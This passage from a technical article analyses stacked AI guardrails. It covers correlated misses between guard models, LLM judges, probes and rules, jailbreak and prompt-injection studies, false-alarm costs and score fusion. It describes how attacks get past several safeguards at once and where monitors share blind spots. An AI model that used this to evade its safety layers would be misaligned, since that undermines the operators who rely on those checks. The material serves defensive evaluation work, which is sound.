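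Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Before entering the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different 200, because a shared set might have led to the same faults being removed from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

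Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 such cases, roughly a tenth of the actual number. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

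Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, which is evidence against a shared teacher being the cause. The programmers gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Knight and Leveson also considered whether testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, which could explain the shared faults.

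Two of the faults show that similar mistakes can lead to very different amounts of overlap between programs' failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer after rounding. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight cases made more than one of the programs fail. The other mistake was forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. It caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were among the 231. The correlation between these two sets of failures is still only 0.40, which is the maximum for failure rates that unequal.

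Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that critics had described their work inaccurately. They had themselves cautioned that their result from one problem might not extend to others. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience.

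Knight and Leveson's experiment is good evidence against assuming independence, but it doesn't show that redundancy is useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that two-out-of-three systems built from its programs were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs, although some were worse than some single programs. The experiment is also an imperfect comparison for guardrails because it used random inputs, while attackers choose theirs deliberately.

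### The beta factor

Engineers who design backup systems for industrial plants often describe shared failures with the *beta factor*, β, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, define it as the share of a channel's failures that have a common cause. A channel is one of several redundant units, such as two pressure sensors on the same tank. If a common cause always disables both channels, and each misses a share *m* of events, then approximately:

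*M* = ((1 − β)*m*)² + β*m*

If each of two layers misses *m* = 10% of attacks, and β = 5% of those misses have a common cause, the combined miss rate *M* is 1.4%, not far above the 1% expected under independence. If *m* is 0.1% and β is the same, *M* is 0.0051%, about 50 times the 0.0001% expected under independence, and almost all of it comes from the common cause.

Engineers can estimate β from failure records, expert judgement or a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions and gives values of 0.5% to 5% for control logic and 1% to 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores seem arbitrary. There is little reason to expect these ranges to apply to guardrails. Reproducing the 5.0% in the example with plain and hard attacks requires a β of about 39%, although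 nothing in that example is a common cause in the engineering sense.

The beta factor also poorly predicts the effect of adding layers, because it assumes that a common cause disables every channel at once. With β at 39%, it predicts that three layers in that example would miss 4.6% of attacks. But they miss only 2.5%, because the third layer catches half of the hard attacks that reach it.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

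Yang proposes a measure that is easier to interpret for a stack, the number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*:

*n* = ln *M* / ln *g*

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(*m*₁*m*₂). *n* is the number of independent layers, each missing a share *g* of attacks, that would have the same joint miss rate as the real stack. In the example with plain and hard attacks, *g* is 0.116 and *M* is 0.0503, so *n* is 2.99 / 2.15, or about 1.4. Adding the third layer raises *n* to only 1.7.

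It would be natural to expect *n* to be 1 when the layers overlap completely, but this is true only if their miss rates are equal. Under complete overlap, *M* equals the smallest miss rate, so the lowest possible value, or floor, is:

floor of *n* = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln *g*

The floor rises as the miss rates move apart, because the weaker layer pulls *g* up while *M* stays at the stronger layer's miss rate:

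| Pair of layers | *M* | *n* | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C, independent | 2% | 2.00 | 1.18 |
| B and C, φ = 0.4 | 6.8% | 1.37 | 1.18 |
| B and C, complete overlap | 10% | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Plain and hard attacks | 5.0% | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Layers that miss 90% and 10%, complete overlap | 10% | 1.91 | 1.91 |

In the last row, *n* is close to 2 although the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses. Yang therefore reports the floor next to *n*, and also places *n* on a scale from the floor (0, complete overlap) to the actual number of layers (1, independence). B and C with a φ of 0.4 score 0.24, and the pair with plain and hard attacks scores 0.39, so the second pair is closer to independence even though their values of *n* are almost the same. If the layers tend to miss different attacks, *n* exceeds the number of layers.

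If no attack in a test gets past every layer, *M* is zero in the sample and *n* can't be calculated. The test then supports only a lower bound on *n*, based on the highest joint miss rate plausible for a sample of that size.

A stack with a higher *n* can still let more attacks through. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks have an *n* of 2 and let 25% through. Two layers that each miss 1% of attacks and share half of their misses have an *n* of 1.15 and let 0.5% through.

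## Measured overlap in real guardrail stacks

Two studies from 2026 measured how often guardrail layers miss the same attacks. Yang tested pattern rules and LLM judges on a fixed list of agent actions, so no attacker could adjust to their verdicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran automated attacks against seven layers, one at a time and together. Two papers from 2025 also report results for combined layers, and one has enough detail to check the multiplication rule.

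### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang's list has 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose. A guard should block 560 of them and allow 379. The other 180 call only for a warning, and Yang left them out of the error rates. The layers were the 174 pattern rules and four models acting as judges, three from Claude (Haiku, Opus and Sonnet) and one from OpenAI. Every layer gave a verdict on every action, so the misses that any two layers share can be counted.

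Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If they missed independently, both would miss 1.1%, or about 6 actions. They both missed 29, or 5.2%. The table compares all ten pairs with the multiplication rule, counting a "review" verdict as a catch:

| Pair | Dangerous actions both missed | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 6.2 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 43 | 10.0 |
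| Opus and Sonnet | 49 | 10.0 |
| OpenAI model and Haiku | 6 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI model and Opus | 6 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI model and Sonnet | 5 | 1.4 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 7.9 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 7.9 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 10 | 12.7 |
| Rules and OpenAI model | 2 | 1.1 |

Pairs of judges shared roughly four to seven times as many misses as multiplying their individual miss rates predicts. The rules and a judge shared about as many misses as predicted.

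The contrast is just as clear under Yang's strict count, which treats "review" as a miss. Pairs of judges provided 1.22 to 1.44 multiplication-equivalent layers, while the rules with a judge provided 1.86 to 2.09. The floors were close to 1 for both groups, so unequal miss rates don't explain the difference. The median φ was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.01 for the rules with a judge.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Pairs that included the OpenAI model scored slightly higher than all-Claude pairs, but Yang has no record of that model's version or settings. Yang then tested a DeepSeek model and kept full records. Each pairing of DeepSeek with another judge was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers under the strict count, about the same as a pair of Claude models.

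Under the strict count, 32 dangerous actions got past all three Claude judges. Adding the OpenAI judge reduced this to 19, and adding the rules reduced it to 2. The rules miss 13.9% of all dangerous actions under this count, so an independent layer of the same strength would be expected to miss about 2.6 of the 19. Two misses are too few to estimate the whole stack's miss rate precisely, but they suggest that the rules were catching different actions from the judges.

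It isn't clear why the judges miss so many of the same actions. Some actions are harder to judge, and Yang estimated that this could explain 32% to 62% of the excess overlap, depending on how the analysis scored difficulty and whether "review" counted as a miss. The remainder doesn't prove that the judges share a blind spot, because the difficulty scores are rough. Yang also checked whether disguised commands were responsible. They got past two judges at once less often than other dangerous actions did, but this comparison is based on very few shared misses.

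The overlap between layers changed less than the individual catch rates did. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude models, an older Sonnet missed 21 dangerous actions, compared with 95 for the newer Sonnet in the original test. Pairs of judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers under the strict count, and the rules paired with a judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18. An operator who changes models would need to measure each layer's miss rate again, but could reasonably expect two judges to keep overlapping.

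### Why better rules added nothing

Yang also tested an extra pack of rules for cloud services. It cut the rule layer's miss rate on dangerous actions by a fifth, but the judges already caught every action it newly caught, so the stack's overall catch rate did not change.

The guard model B and the LLM judge C from the running example show how this can happen. B misses 200 of 1,000 attacks, C misses 100, and 68 get past both. Suppose B's developers cut its misses from 200 to 160, but C already stops all 40 newly caught attacks. B's catch rate rises from 80% to 84%, but 68 attacks still get past both layers. φ rises from 0.40 to 0.47 because C also misses a larger share of the attacks that B still misses.

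The same thing happened in Yang's data. Almost all of the new catches were in the collection of cloud-related actions, and the number of misses that the rules shared with each judge there stayed the same. The φ between the rules and Sonnet rose from 0.18 to 0.27, counting "review" as a catch. The developers had written rules for the dangerous actions that were easiest to recognise, which the judges could also recognise.

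A weak layer can still help if it catches what the other layers miss. Another set of rules in the study missed 85.7% of dangerous actions, but caught some that three judges had all missed. Developers who want to improve a stack should therefore start with the attacks that get past every layer. Yang's evidence that better rules can be redundant comes from one rule pack and fewer than 20 new catches, so it can't show how often this happens.

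### What Yang's data can't establish

Finding no clear overlap between the rules' misses and a judge's misses does not show that they miss independently. Yang tested for independence with an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed by the odds that it misses one the rules caught. If the misses are independent, the ratio is 1. Before collecting the final set of verdicts, Yang decided to accept independence only if the data ruled out all ratios below one half and above two.

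None of the four pairs passed. For the rules and Haiku, the 90% interval runs from 0.56 to 2.32. With these miss rates, that corresponds to about 5 to 14 shared misses, compared with 8 under independence. Multiplying the miss rates could therefore give almost exactly the right joint miss rate for this pair, or understate it by nearly half.

A layer can also miss a lot even when its misses are independent of the other layers' misses. In the cloud collection, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions, so they would let through about half of what a judge missed even if the misses were independent. That collection has only 87 dangerous actions, too few to show whether the rules overlap less with judges than judges do with each other. The difference is clear only when Yang pools all three collections.

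### Three measures of shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied chatbot jailbreaks rather than agent actions. Their stack contains a filter for unlikely text, a filter for anomalous tokens, two probes, and a guard model with 8 billion parameters. Two other safeguards change how the protected model responds. One adds an instruction that encourages refusal. The other sends several altered copies of the prompt to the model and returns a response of the most common type, either a refusal or an answer.

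They tried to make the protected model carry out 100 harmful behaviours, such as answering a particular dangerous question. For each behaviour, they used an automated search to look for a prompt that would work. They ran the search three times per behaviour, giving 300 attempts for each arrangement of layers. Most of their results come from Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training.

They distinguish three quantities that people often treat as the same:

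- **Vulnerable behaviours.** Attack each layer separately and record which of the 100 behaviours succeed. This shows whether two layers are vulnerable to the same requests, although the successful prompts may be different.
- **Missed prompts.** Give every layer exactly the same prompts and record which ones succeed. This is the kind of data that the formula for the joint miss rate *M* needs.
- **The assembled stack's failure rate.** Attack all the layers together and count how often the attack succeeds. This comes closest to what an attacker would face.

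### Correlation without any layers

In the study's most useful control, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the model with no layers around it. They ran the search three times and compared which behaviours succeeded in each run. The correlation between runs averaged 0.620. Since there were no layers to share a weakness, this correlation must have come mainly from some behaviours being easier to obtain than others.

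They then calculated the same correlation for pairs of layers that they had attacked separately. For the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, it ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. This is not strong evidence that these layers share weaknesses, because the highest value is only 0.026 above the control's 0.620, and the three comparisons between undefended runs differed from one another by as much as 0.094.

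The layers are still far from independent. The control only rules out their design as the cause of the overlap. Even the two probes, which read the same model and learned from the same data, overlapped barely more than the control. The average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171 when Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behaviour succeeded against the undefended model. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect of varying difficulty in separately written programs, but here the shared failures come from behaviours that are easy to elicit.

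Pairs that include the guard model had much lower correlations, between 0.014 and 0.110, but these are not evidence of diversity, because φ cannot be high when two guardrails fail at very different rates. The attack succeeded on 3% of behaviours against the guard model and 72% against the likelihood filter, which limits φ to about 0.11. The measured value for this pair was 0.110, so as far as the data can show, the likelihood filter failed on every behaviour that the guard model failed on.

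### The same prompts

To measure overlap on shared prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from eight searches, one for each layer and one for the undefended model. They sent all 800 prompts to every layer.

The likelihood filter and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1.000 because neither blocked any prompts. The protected model gave its usual response in both cases, so the results were identical. The correlation is therefore not evidence that they share a blind spot. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts, while the other probe blocked 30 and the anomaly filter blocked 7, so those two also had little effect.

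Two layers may therefore correlate perfectly only because both thresholds are too high to catch these attacks. To detect this, Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend also recording each prompt's result with no layers in place. If a layer's results match the undefended model's on every prompt, that layer does nothing against the attack, whatever its correlation with other layers.

### Attacking the assembled stack

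Alotaibi and Ahmed finally attacked several combinations of layers as complete stacks. For each one, they compared the attack success rate with a prediction from the single-layer attacks, namely the share of behaviours that had succeeded against every layer separately:

| Stack | Attack success rate, assembled | Predicted from single-layer attacks | Best layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
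| Six layers, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly filter | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Probe and refusal instruction | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter and altered copies | 66% | 59% | 65% |

The prediction already allows for overlap, because it counts the behaviours that all the attacks had in common. Multiplying the six layers' attack success rates would be wrong here even if the layers were independent, because each rate includes the protected model's own refusals, which would be counted six times. The result would be 14%, much lower than the 47% in the table.

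Even the more careful prediction was too optimistic for the six-layer stack and all four pairs. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the layers that single-layer tests can't detect. Chance in the search probably also explains much of the error. One search against the undefended model succeeds on 74% of behaviours. With a correlation of 0.620, two searches would both succeed on only 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67%. The same seven-point gap would therefore appear with no layers, because a behaviour drops out of the prediction whenever one search fails by chance.

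Comparing the stack with its best layer avoids most of this problem, because each figure comes from one search per behaviour. None of the four pairs did better than its better layer alone. Six layers reduced the attack success rate only from 65% to 57%, with many more refusals of harmless requests. Adding the guard model reduced it to 2%, but the guard model alone reduced it to 3%. A different attack method raised the guard model's rate from 3% to 19%.

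Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests more readily. Attacks on the six-layer stack succeeded on 6.3% of behaviours, compared with the predicted 1.3% and with 5.3% for the best layer alone. None of 300 attempts got past all seven layers. Attacks on the undefended model succeeded on only about 15% of behaviours, so there was too little data to compare the layers' correlations reliably.

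### What the revision changed

The study's result for the six-layer stack reversed between versions. In the first version, from August 2026, the single-layer attacks predicted a success rate of 19%, but the attack on the assembled stack never succeeded, which could suggest that layers combine much better than their separate results predict. In the November 2026 revision, the predicted rate was 47% and the measured rate was 57%, so the stack stopped fewer attacks than predicted.

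The first version used one random seed for every search, so two layers that neither blocked anything nor changed the search's goal would face identical attacks and therefore appear to fail together. The revision gave each search its own seed, ran everything three times and added the comparison with an undefended model.

The thresholds also changed. In the first version, they were set using the same 100 harmless prompts later used to measure false alarms. When Alotaibi and Ahmed set them on outside data, the attack success rate against the anomaly filter rose from 35% to 64%. So much changed that nobody can tell which change reversed the result. The original 0% was also a weak finding, because the search had found no prompt that all six layers would accept, and a better search might have found one.

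Yang's paper points out that its correlations between judges are similar to the 0.30 to 0.75 in the first version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper. That agreement means less now that Alotaibi and Ahmed's revision has shown a correlation of 0.620 with no layers present. Yang's measurements don't have this problem, because all the layers judged the same fixed actions and there was no search to repeat.

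### LLMail-Inject

A public contest produced a much larger set of shared verdicts. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe how 839 people tried to trick an AI email assistant into sending an email that its user hadn't asked for. The contestants sent the assistant messages with hidden instructions.

After the contest's main phase, the organisers ran their four detectors on the 25,323 attacks that had made the assistant try to send an email. The detectors were a text classifier, an LLM judge and two versions of TaskTracker, a probe that compares a model's activations before and after it reads the emails. One version uses activations from the model Phi-3 and the other from Phi-4. The text classifier missed 39.6% of the attacks, the Phi-3 probe 23.9%, the Phi-4 probe 11.9% and the judge 0.6%.

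Abdelnabi and colleagues also report how many attacks each combination caught under a veto rule. The joint miss rates can therefore be set beside the products:

| Combination | Joint miss rate *M* | Product of the miss rates |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and Phi-3 probe | 11.0% | 9.5% |
| Text classifier and Phi-4 probe | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| Both probes | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| Text classifier and both probes | 4.4% | 1.1% |
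| Text classifier and judge | 0.4% | 0.24% |
| Phi-3 probe and judge | 0.4% | 0.14% |
| Phi-4 probe and judge | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| All four | 0.2% | 0.007% |

Multiplying miss rates works fairly well for the text classifier and the Phi-3 probe, which have a φ of only 0.07. It works badly for the two probes, which have a φ of 0.32 and together miss more than 2.5 times as many attacks as predicted. As in Yang's study, detectors of the same type overlap more. But the text classifier and the Phi-4 probe also miss about 60% more attacks than predicted, so using different types doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction.

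The error is largest for the full stack. Multiplying the detectors' miss rates predicts that fewer than 2 of the 25,323 attacks would get past all four, but about 50 did. The judge alone missed about 150, and these were unusually hard for the other detectors too. The Phi-4 probe missed 12% of all attacks but roughly half of the ones that got past the judge. These counts are approximate because the rates for combinations that include the judge are rounded to a tenth of a percentage point.

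These results may still understate the overlap that a determined attacker could find. Participants knew which defence they were facing, and many tailored their emails to a single detector. An email written to fool the text classifier was not designed to fool a probe as well. An attacker trying to get past all the detectors at once would look for emails that fool them all.

The contest also included levels that combined every defence. On the hardest type of task, 31.8% of the teams that tried eventually succeeded against the judge alone, and 16.6% succeeded against all the defences together. Stacking made the task harder, but these are percentages of teams, not of individual attacks, so they can't show whether the multiplication rule holds.

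### LlamaFirewall

Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports a combined result for two layers that protect AI agents. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that does early screening with little compute. AlignmentCheck uses a larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, to look for signs that an attack has diverted the agent from its task. Together, the two layers reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public set of prompt injection tests.

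They therefore let through about 10% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Two independent layers that each missed 32% would give this result, but so would one layer that missed 10% and another that added nothing. The stack works on these tests, but the combined rate doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from having two layers. *LlamaFirewall* acknowledges that AgentDojo mostly covers one narrow class of attack, and that PromptGuard 2 alone may be less effective against more varied ones.

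### Which pairs come close to multiplication

The best evidence that miss rates multiply comes from pairs of guardrails that detect attacks in different ways (Yang's pattern rules with an LLM judge, and the email contest's text classifier with the Phi-3 probe). The joint miss rate was within about a fifth of the product of the two individual miss rates, except in Yang's pair with the OpenAI judge, where only two attacks got past both guardrails.

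Pairs of the same type did much worse. Yang's range of 1.2 to 1.4 multiplication-equivalent layers gives a rough planning figure for two LLM judges. If each misses 10% of attacks, together they would miss about 4% to 6%, instead of the 1% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. Buying the second judge from another company is unlikely to lower the combined rate much.

Neither of the 2026 studies tested a guard model alongside an LLM judge, the pairing of B and C in the running example. The closest match is the email contest's text classifier and judge. Together they missed 0.4% of attacks, compared with the 0.24% predicted by multiplying their individual miss rates. Even allowing for rounding, they missed at least a third more attacks than predicted.

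Mixed pairs also lose much of their advantage when the attacks are hard for every layer. Yang ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky code snippets that another research team had collected. Under the strict count, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed 60% to 73%. On the scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, down from at least 0.86 on Yang's own collections. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Near-independence that an operator measures on familiar attacks may therefore not hold for attacks that most layers miss.

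## False alarms and the price of each added layer

Under a veto rule, a harmless request gets an answer only if every layer allows it, so each new layer brings false alarms as well as catches. If the layers make these mistakes independently, the false alarm rate of the stack, *F*, is:

*F* = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₙ)

Layers A, B and C in the running example have false alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, so *F* is 1 − (0.995 × 0.99 × 0.98), or 3.47%. With rates this small, *F* is almost the same as their sum.

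Independence matters much less for false alarms than for misses. If the layers tend to block the same harmless requests, *F* falls, but it can't fall below the 2% that C blocks on its own. If they never block the same harmless request, *F* is 3.5%. By contrast, the joint miss rate of the same three layers could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

The individual rates in the example are plausible for ordinary requests. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on guardrails for encrypted text, reports that Llama Guard wrongly blocked 1.37% of 805 ordinary instructions and 2.20% of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. Two other guards blocked 0.06% and 0.17% of the two sets combined, but they also let more attacks through.

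The next table shows what each layer adds when a million requests include 100 attacks:

| Layers in place | Attacks caught | Harmless requests blocked | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5,000 | 83 |
| A and B | 92 | 14,900 | 310 |
| A, B and C | 99 | 34,600 | 2,700 |

The number of false alarms per additional attack caught rises steeply with each new layer, because fewer uncaught attacks remain but nearly as many harmless requests do. The order of the layers also matters. Adding A last blocks about 4,900 more harmless requests and catches 1.2 more attacks, or roughly 4,000 false alarms per catch, even though A has the lowest false alarm rate of the three layers.

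### The base-rate problem

Only about one in 350 of the full stack's blocks stops an attack, even though the stack catches 99.2% of attacks and wrongly blocks only 3.47% of harmless requests. The reason is that harmless requests outnumber attacks by almost 10,000 to 1. If *b* is the base rate, meaning the share of all requests that are attacks, and *D* is the stack's catch rate, then:

share of blocks that are attacks = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

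When attacks are rare, the share of blocked requests that are attacks depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, *F*. Raising the catch rate, *D*, to 100% would add less than one catch per million requests. *F* would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the blocked requests to be attacks.

People often overlook the base rate when they judge a test by its accuracy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

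Axelsson then applied the same reasoning to software that detects intrusions on a computer network. He assumed a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both and has a false alarm rate of 0.001% raises about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it raises 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of its alarms are real. Citing studies of power stations and factories, Axelsson suggested that operators stop trusting an alarm well before that point. When he compared his requirement with published tests, the best detectors came close to meeting it, but several had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

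An intrusion alarm goes to a security officer, whereas a guardrail usually blocks the request by itself. The 34,600 false alarms then take no staff time, but each leaves a harmless request unanswered. An operator who only blocks requests can therefore judge *F* by what users will accept, but one who also suspends accounts or sends blocked requests to human reviewers needs to know what share of the blocks are attacks.

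Anthropic's classifiers show how low *F* may need to be. The first version refused 0.38% of production traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues say this limited its viability for deployment. At the later system's flag rate of 0.05%, a million requests would produce 500 flags. If 100 of the million were attacks, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct.

### Fewer false alarms by voting

A two-out-of-three vote blocks a harmless request only when at least two layers wrongly flag it. In the running example, if false alarms are independent, this happens to 0.035% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, the vote wrongly blocks about 350, a hundredth as many as the veto, and catches 88 attacks, compared with the veto's 99. About one in five requests the vote blocks is an attack.

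The low rate depends heavily on the layers raising false alarms independently. If C also blocks every harmless request that B blocks, the vote's false alarm rate is at least 1%, nearly 30 times higher. Harmless questions about security or chemistry could easily cause this overlap, because they resemble attacks to several layers at once.

*CivicShield* (2026) proposes a softer alternative for government chatbots, in which each flag adds to a running risk score and only a high total leads to a refusal. The paper estimates that if any one of seven layers could refuse a query on its own, the chatbot would refuse 7.8% of legitimate queries, a rate it calls unacceptable for a public service. With the risk score, the estimate falls below 3%, assuming that only 30% of flagged queries accumulate enough risk to be blocked. The risk score could also let some flagged attacks through.

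### Comparing stacks at the same false alarm rate

The comparisons so far keep each layer's threshold fixed. Under that condition, a stack catches more attacks than one layer partly because it blocks more inputs overall, including harmless ones. An operator could get some of that gain by lowering the threshold of a single layer. A fairer comparison sets the thresholds so that every arrangement has the same false alarm rate.

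Suppose a detector's scores for harmless requests follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for attacks follow the same curve centred on 2.5. With a threshold of 2.33, it blocks 1% of harmless requests and catches 57% of attacks. Three detectors of this quality, with independent scores, can use the same 1% budget in several ways:

| Arrangement | False alarm rate of each detector | Catch rate of each detector | Catch rate of the arrangement |
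|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 57% | 57% |
| Three, veto | 0.33% | 42% | 80% |
| Three, two-out-of-three vote | 5.9% | 83% | 92% |
| Three, scores added together | no separate thresholds | no separate thresholds | 98% |

The veto still beats a single detector, but by less than it does at fixed thresholds, because each detector has to use a higher threshold. Voting does better than the veto here because two detectors rarely make the same mistake, so each can use a much lower threshold.

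If the three detectors are identical, they all block the same requests. With the veto thresholds in the table, they catch 42% of attacks, fewer than the 57% that one detector catches using the whole budget. They also block only 0.33% of harmless requests, so an operator who measured this could lower the thresholds until *F* returned to 1%, which would bring the catch rate back to 57%. The loss comes from dividing the budget as if the detectors were independent.

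### Why adding the scores works best

A veto discards most of the information in the scores because it uses only whether each one exceeded its threshold, which is 2.71 in the example. A request that scores 1.5 on all three detectors gets through, although those scores are about 6.5 times as likely to come from an attack as from a harmless request. A request that scores 2.8, −0.5 and −0.5 is blocked, although those scores are about 130 times as likely to come from a harmless request as from an attack.

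Adding the scores before applying a threshold, a form of *score fusion*, corrects both decisions. For a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold on the total is 4.03. The first request totals 4.5, so the system blocks it, and the second totals 1.8, so the system lets it through.

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933, no other rule can do better in this example. The likelihood ratio for a set of scores is their probability for an attack divided by their probability for a harmless request. Among all rules with the same false alarm rate, blocking the requests with the highest likelihood ratios catches the most attacks.

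The likelihood ratios of independent scores multiply, so their logarithms add. For each detector in this example, the logarithm of the ratio for a score *s* is 2.5*s* − 3.125, so the total for three detectors depends only on the sum of their scores. Adding three independent scores also increases the distance between the two curves from 2.5 standard deviations to 2.5 × √3 = 4.33, which produces the 98% catch rate.

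Real detectors seldom meet these conditions exactly. A simple sum is best only when the detectors are equally good and have suitably shaped score curves; otherwise, the operator has to convert or weight the scores. Correlated scores also reduce the benefit. If every pair of detectors has scores with a correlation of 0.5, both among attacks and among harmless requests, the sum catches 77% of attacks instead of 98%. Score fusion also needs a score from every layer, so it can't directly use an LLM judge that returns only a verdict. Running every layer on every request also takes more computation than a cascade.

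The lemma also assumes that the distribution of attack scores is known and stays the same, but attackers can break this assumption. If a new kind of attack gets a very low score from one detector, that score can cancel out high scores from the other two. A veto would still block the attack if either high score passed its threshold. Axelsson noted that it was still an open question how far general results from detection theory apply to intrusion detection.

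Some evidence supports using score fusion in real guardrails. Anthropic's averaging cascade performed better on stored jailbreaks than its classifier did alone, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the probe and the classifier detect different signals. This evidence doesn't show that Anthropic's weights are the best possible.

### Refusals in the seven-layer stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured what their seven-layer stack costs harmless users. They used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to their harmful ones, and 400 prompts from OR-Bench. They counted a refusal whenever a prompt got no answer, whether a filter blocked it or the model declined. These are the results for Vicuna-7B:

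| Arrangement | Matched harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no added layers | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model alone | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal instruction alone | 39% | 86% |
| Refused by at least one layer when tested separately | 60% | 90% |
| Prediction if the layers refused independently | 81% | 97% |
| Seven layers assembled | 83% | 99.5% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude from the gap between the measured 60% and the predicted 81% that the layers refuse many of the same harmless prompts. Part of that gap exists because multiplying the layers' rates counts the model's own refusals (8%) seven times, as it did with the attack success rates. If the model refuses the same eight prompts in every test and the layers' additional refusals are independent, the prediction falls to about 68%. The layers' own mistakes therefore overlap less than the original gap suggests.

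The assembled stack refused all 60 of the matched prompts that at least one layer had refused separately, plus 23 that no layer had refused. The additional refusals are possible because two of the safeguards, the refusal instruction and the altered copies of the prompt, change how the model responds. If each layer's verdict were fixed, letting any layer veto a prompt could not produce them. The model might answer a slightly garbled question, or a clear question with the instruction, but refuse when both safeguards are active.

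Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to this kind of interaction. The stack without the guard model still refused 82% of the matched prompts, so the guard model isn't needed to produce the effect. But they report refusals of harmless prompts for only these two stacks, which isn't enough to identify which combination of layers is responsible.

Adding the other six layers to the guard model lowered the attack success rate by only one percentage point but raised refusals of the matched harmless prompts from 26% to 83%. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the full stack refused all 500 harmless prompts, although the model without added layers had already refused half of the matched prompts and 88% of those from OR-Bench.

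Ordinary users would see fewer refusals than in these tests, because both test sets contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Even for one layer, the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one probe's threshold to block about 1% of general instructions, and it then blocked 26% of the matched prompts. An operator therefore needs to measure false alarms with all the layers running together, using requests from the people it will serve.

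### Safeguards that raise every refusal

Whether a safeguard is worth its false alarms depends on whether it helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones or just makes it refuse more of both. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the first effect *harmfulness discrimination* and the second *safety shift*. In the normal-curve example, better discrimination moves the two curves further apart, while a safety shift resembles lowering the threshold.

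To separate the effects, the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images and text, whether it would answer or refuse each query, and recorded its probability of refusing. Safety reminders and additional training made the model more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless queries. Some methods that rewrote the query, for example by analysing the user's intention, widened the gap in refusal probability between harmful and harmless queries.

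They then measured actual responses on two sets of image-and-text queries. MOSSBench is the harder test of false alarms because its harmless queries look suspicious. The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter version of the model:

| Safeguards | MM-SafetyBench: harmful refused | MM-SafetyBench: harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful refused | MOSSBench: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
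| None | 10% | 97% | 30% | 96% |
| Safety reminder | 18% | 96% | 47% | 92% |
| Safety training | 13% | 98% | 49% | 88% |
| Reminder and training | 35% | 96% | 74% | 62% |
| Intention analysis | 11% | 96% | 26% | 97% |
| Reminder and intention analysis | 27% | 96% | 49% | 90% |

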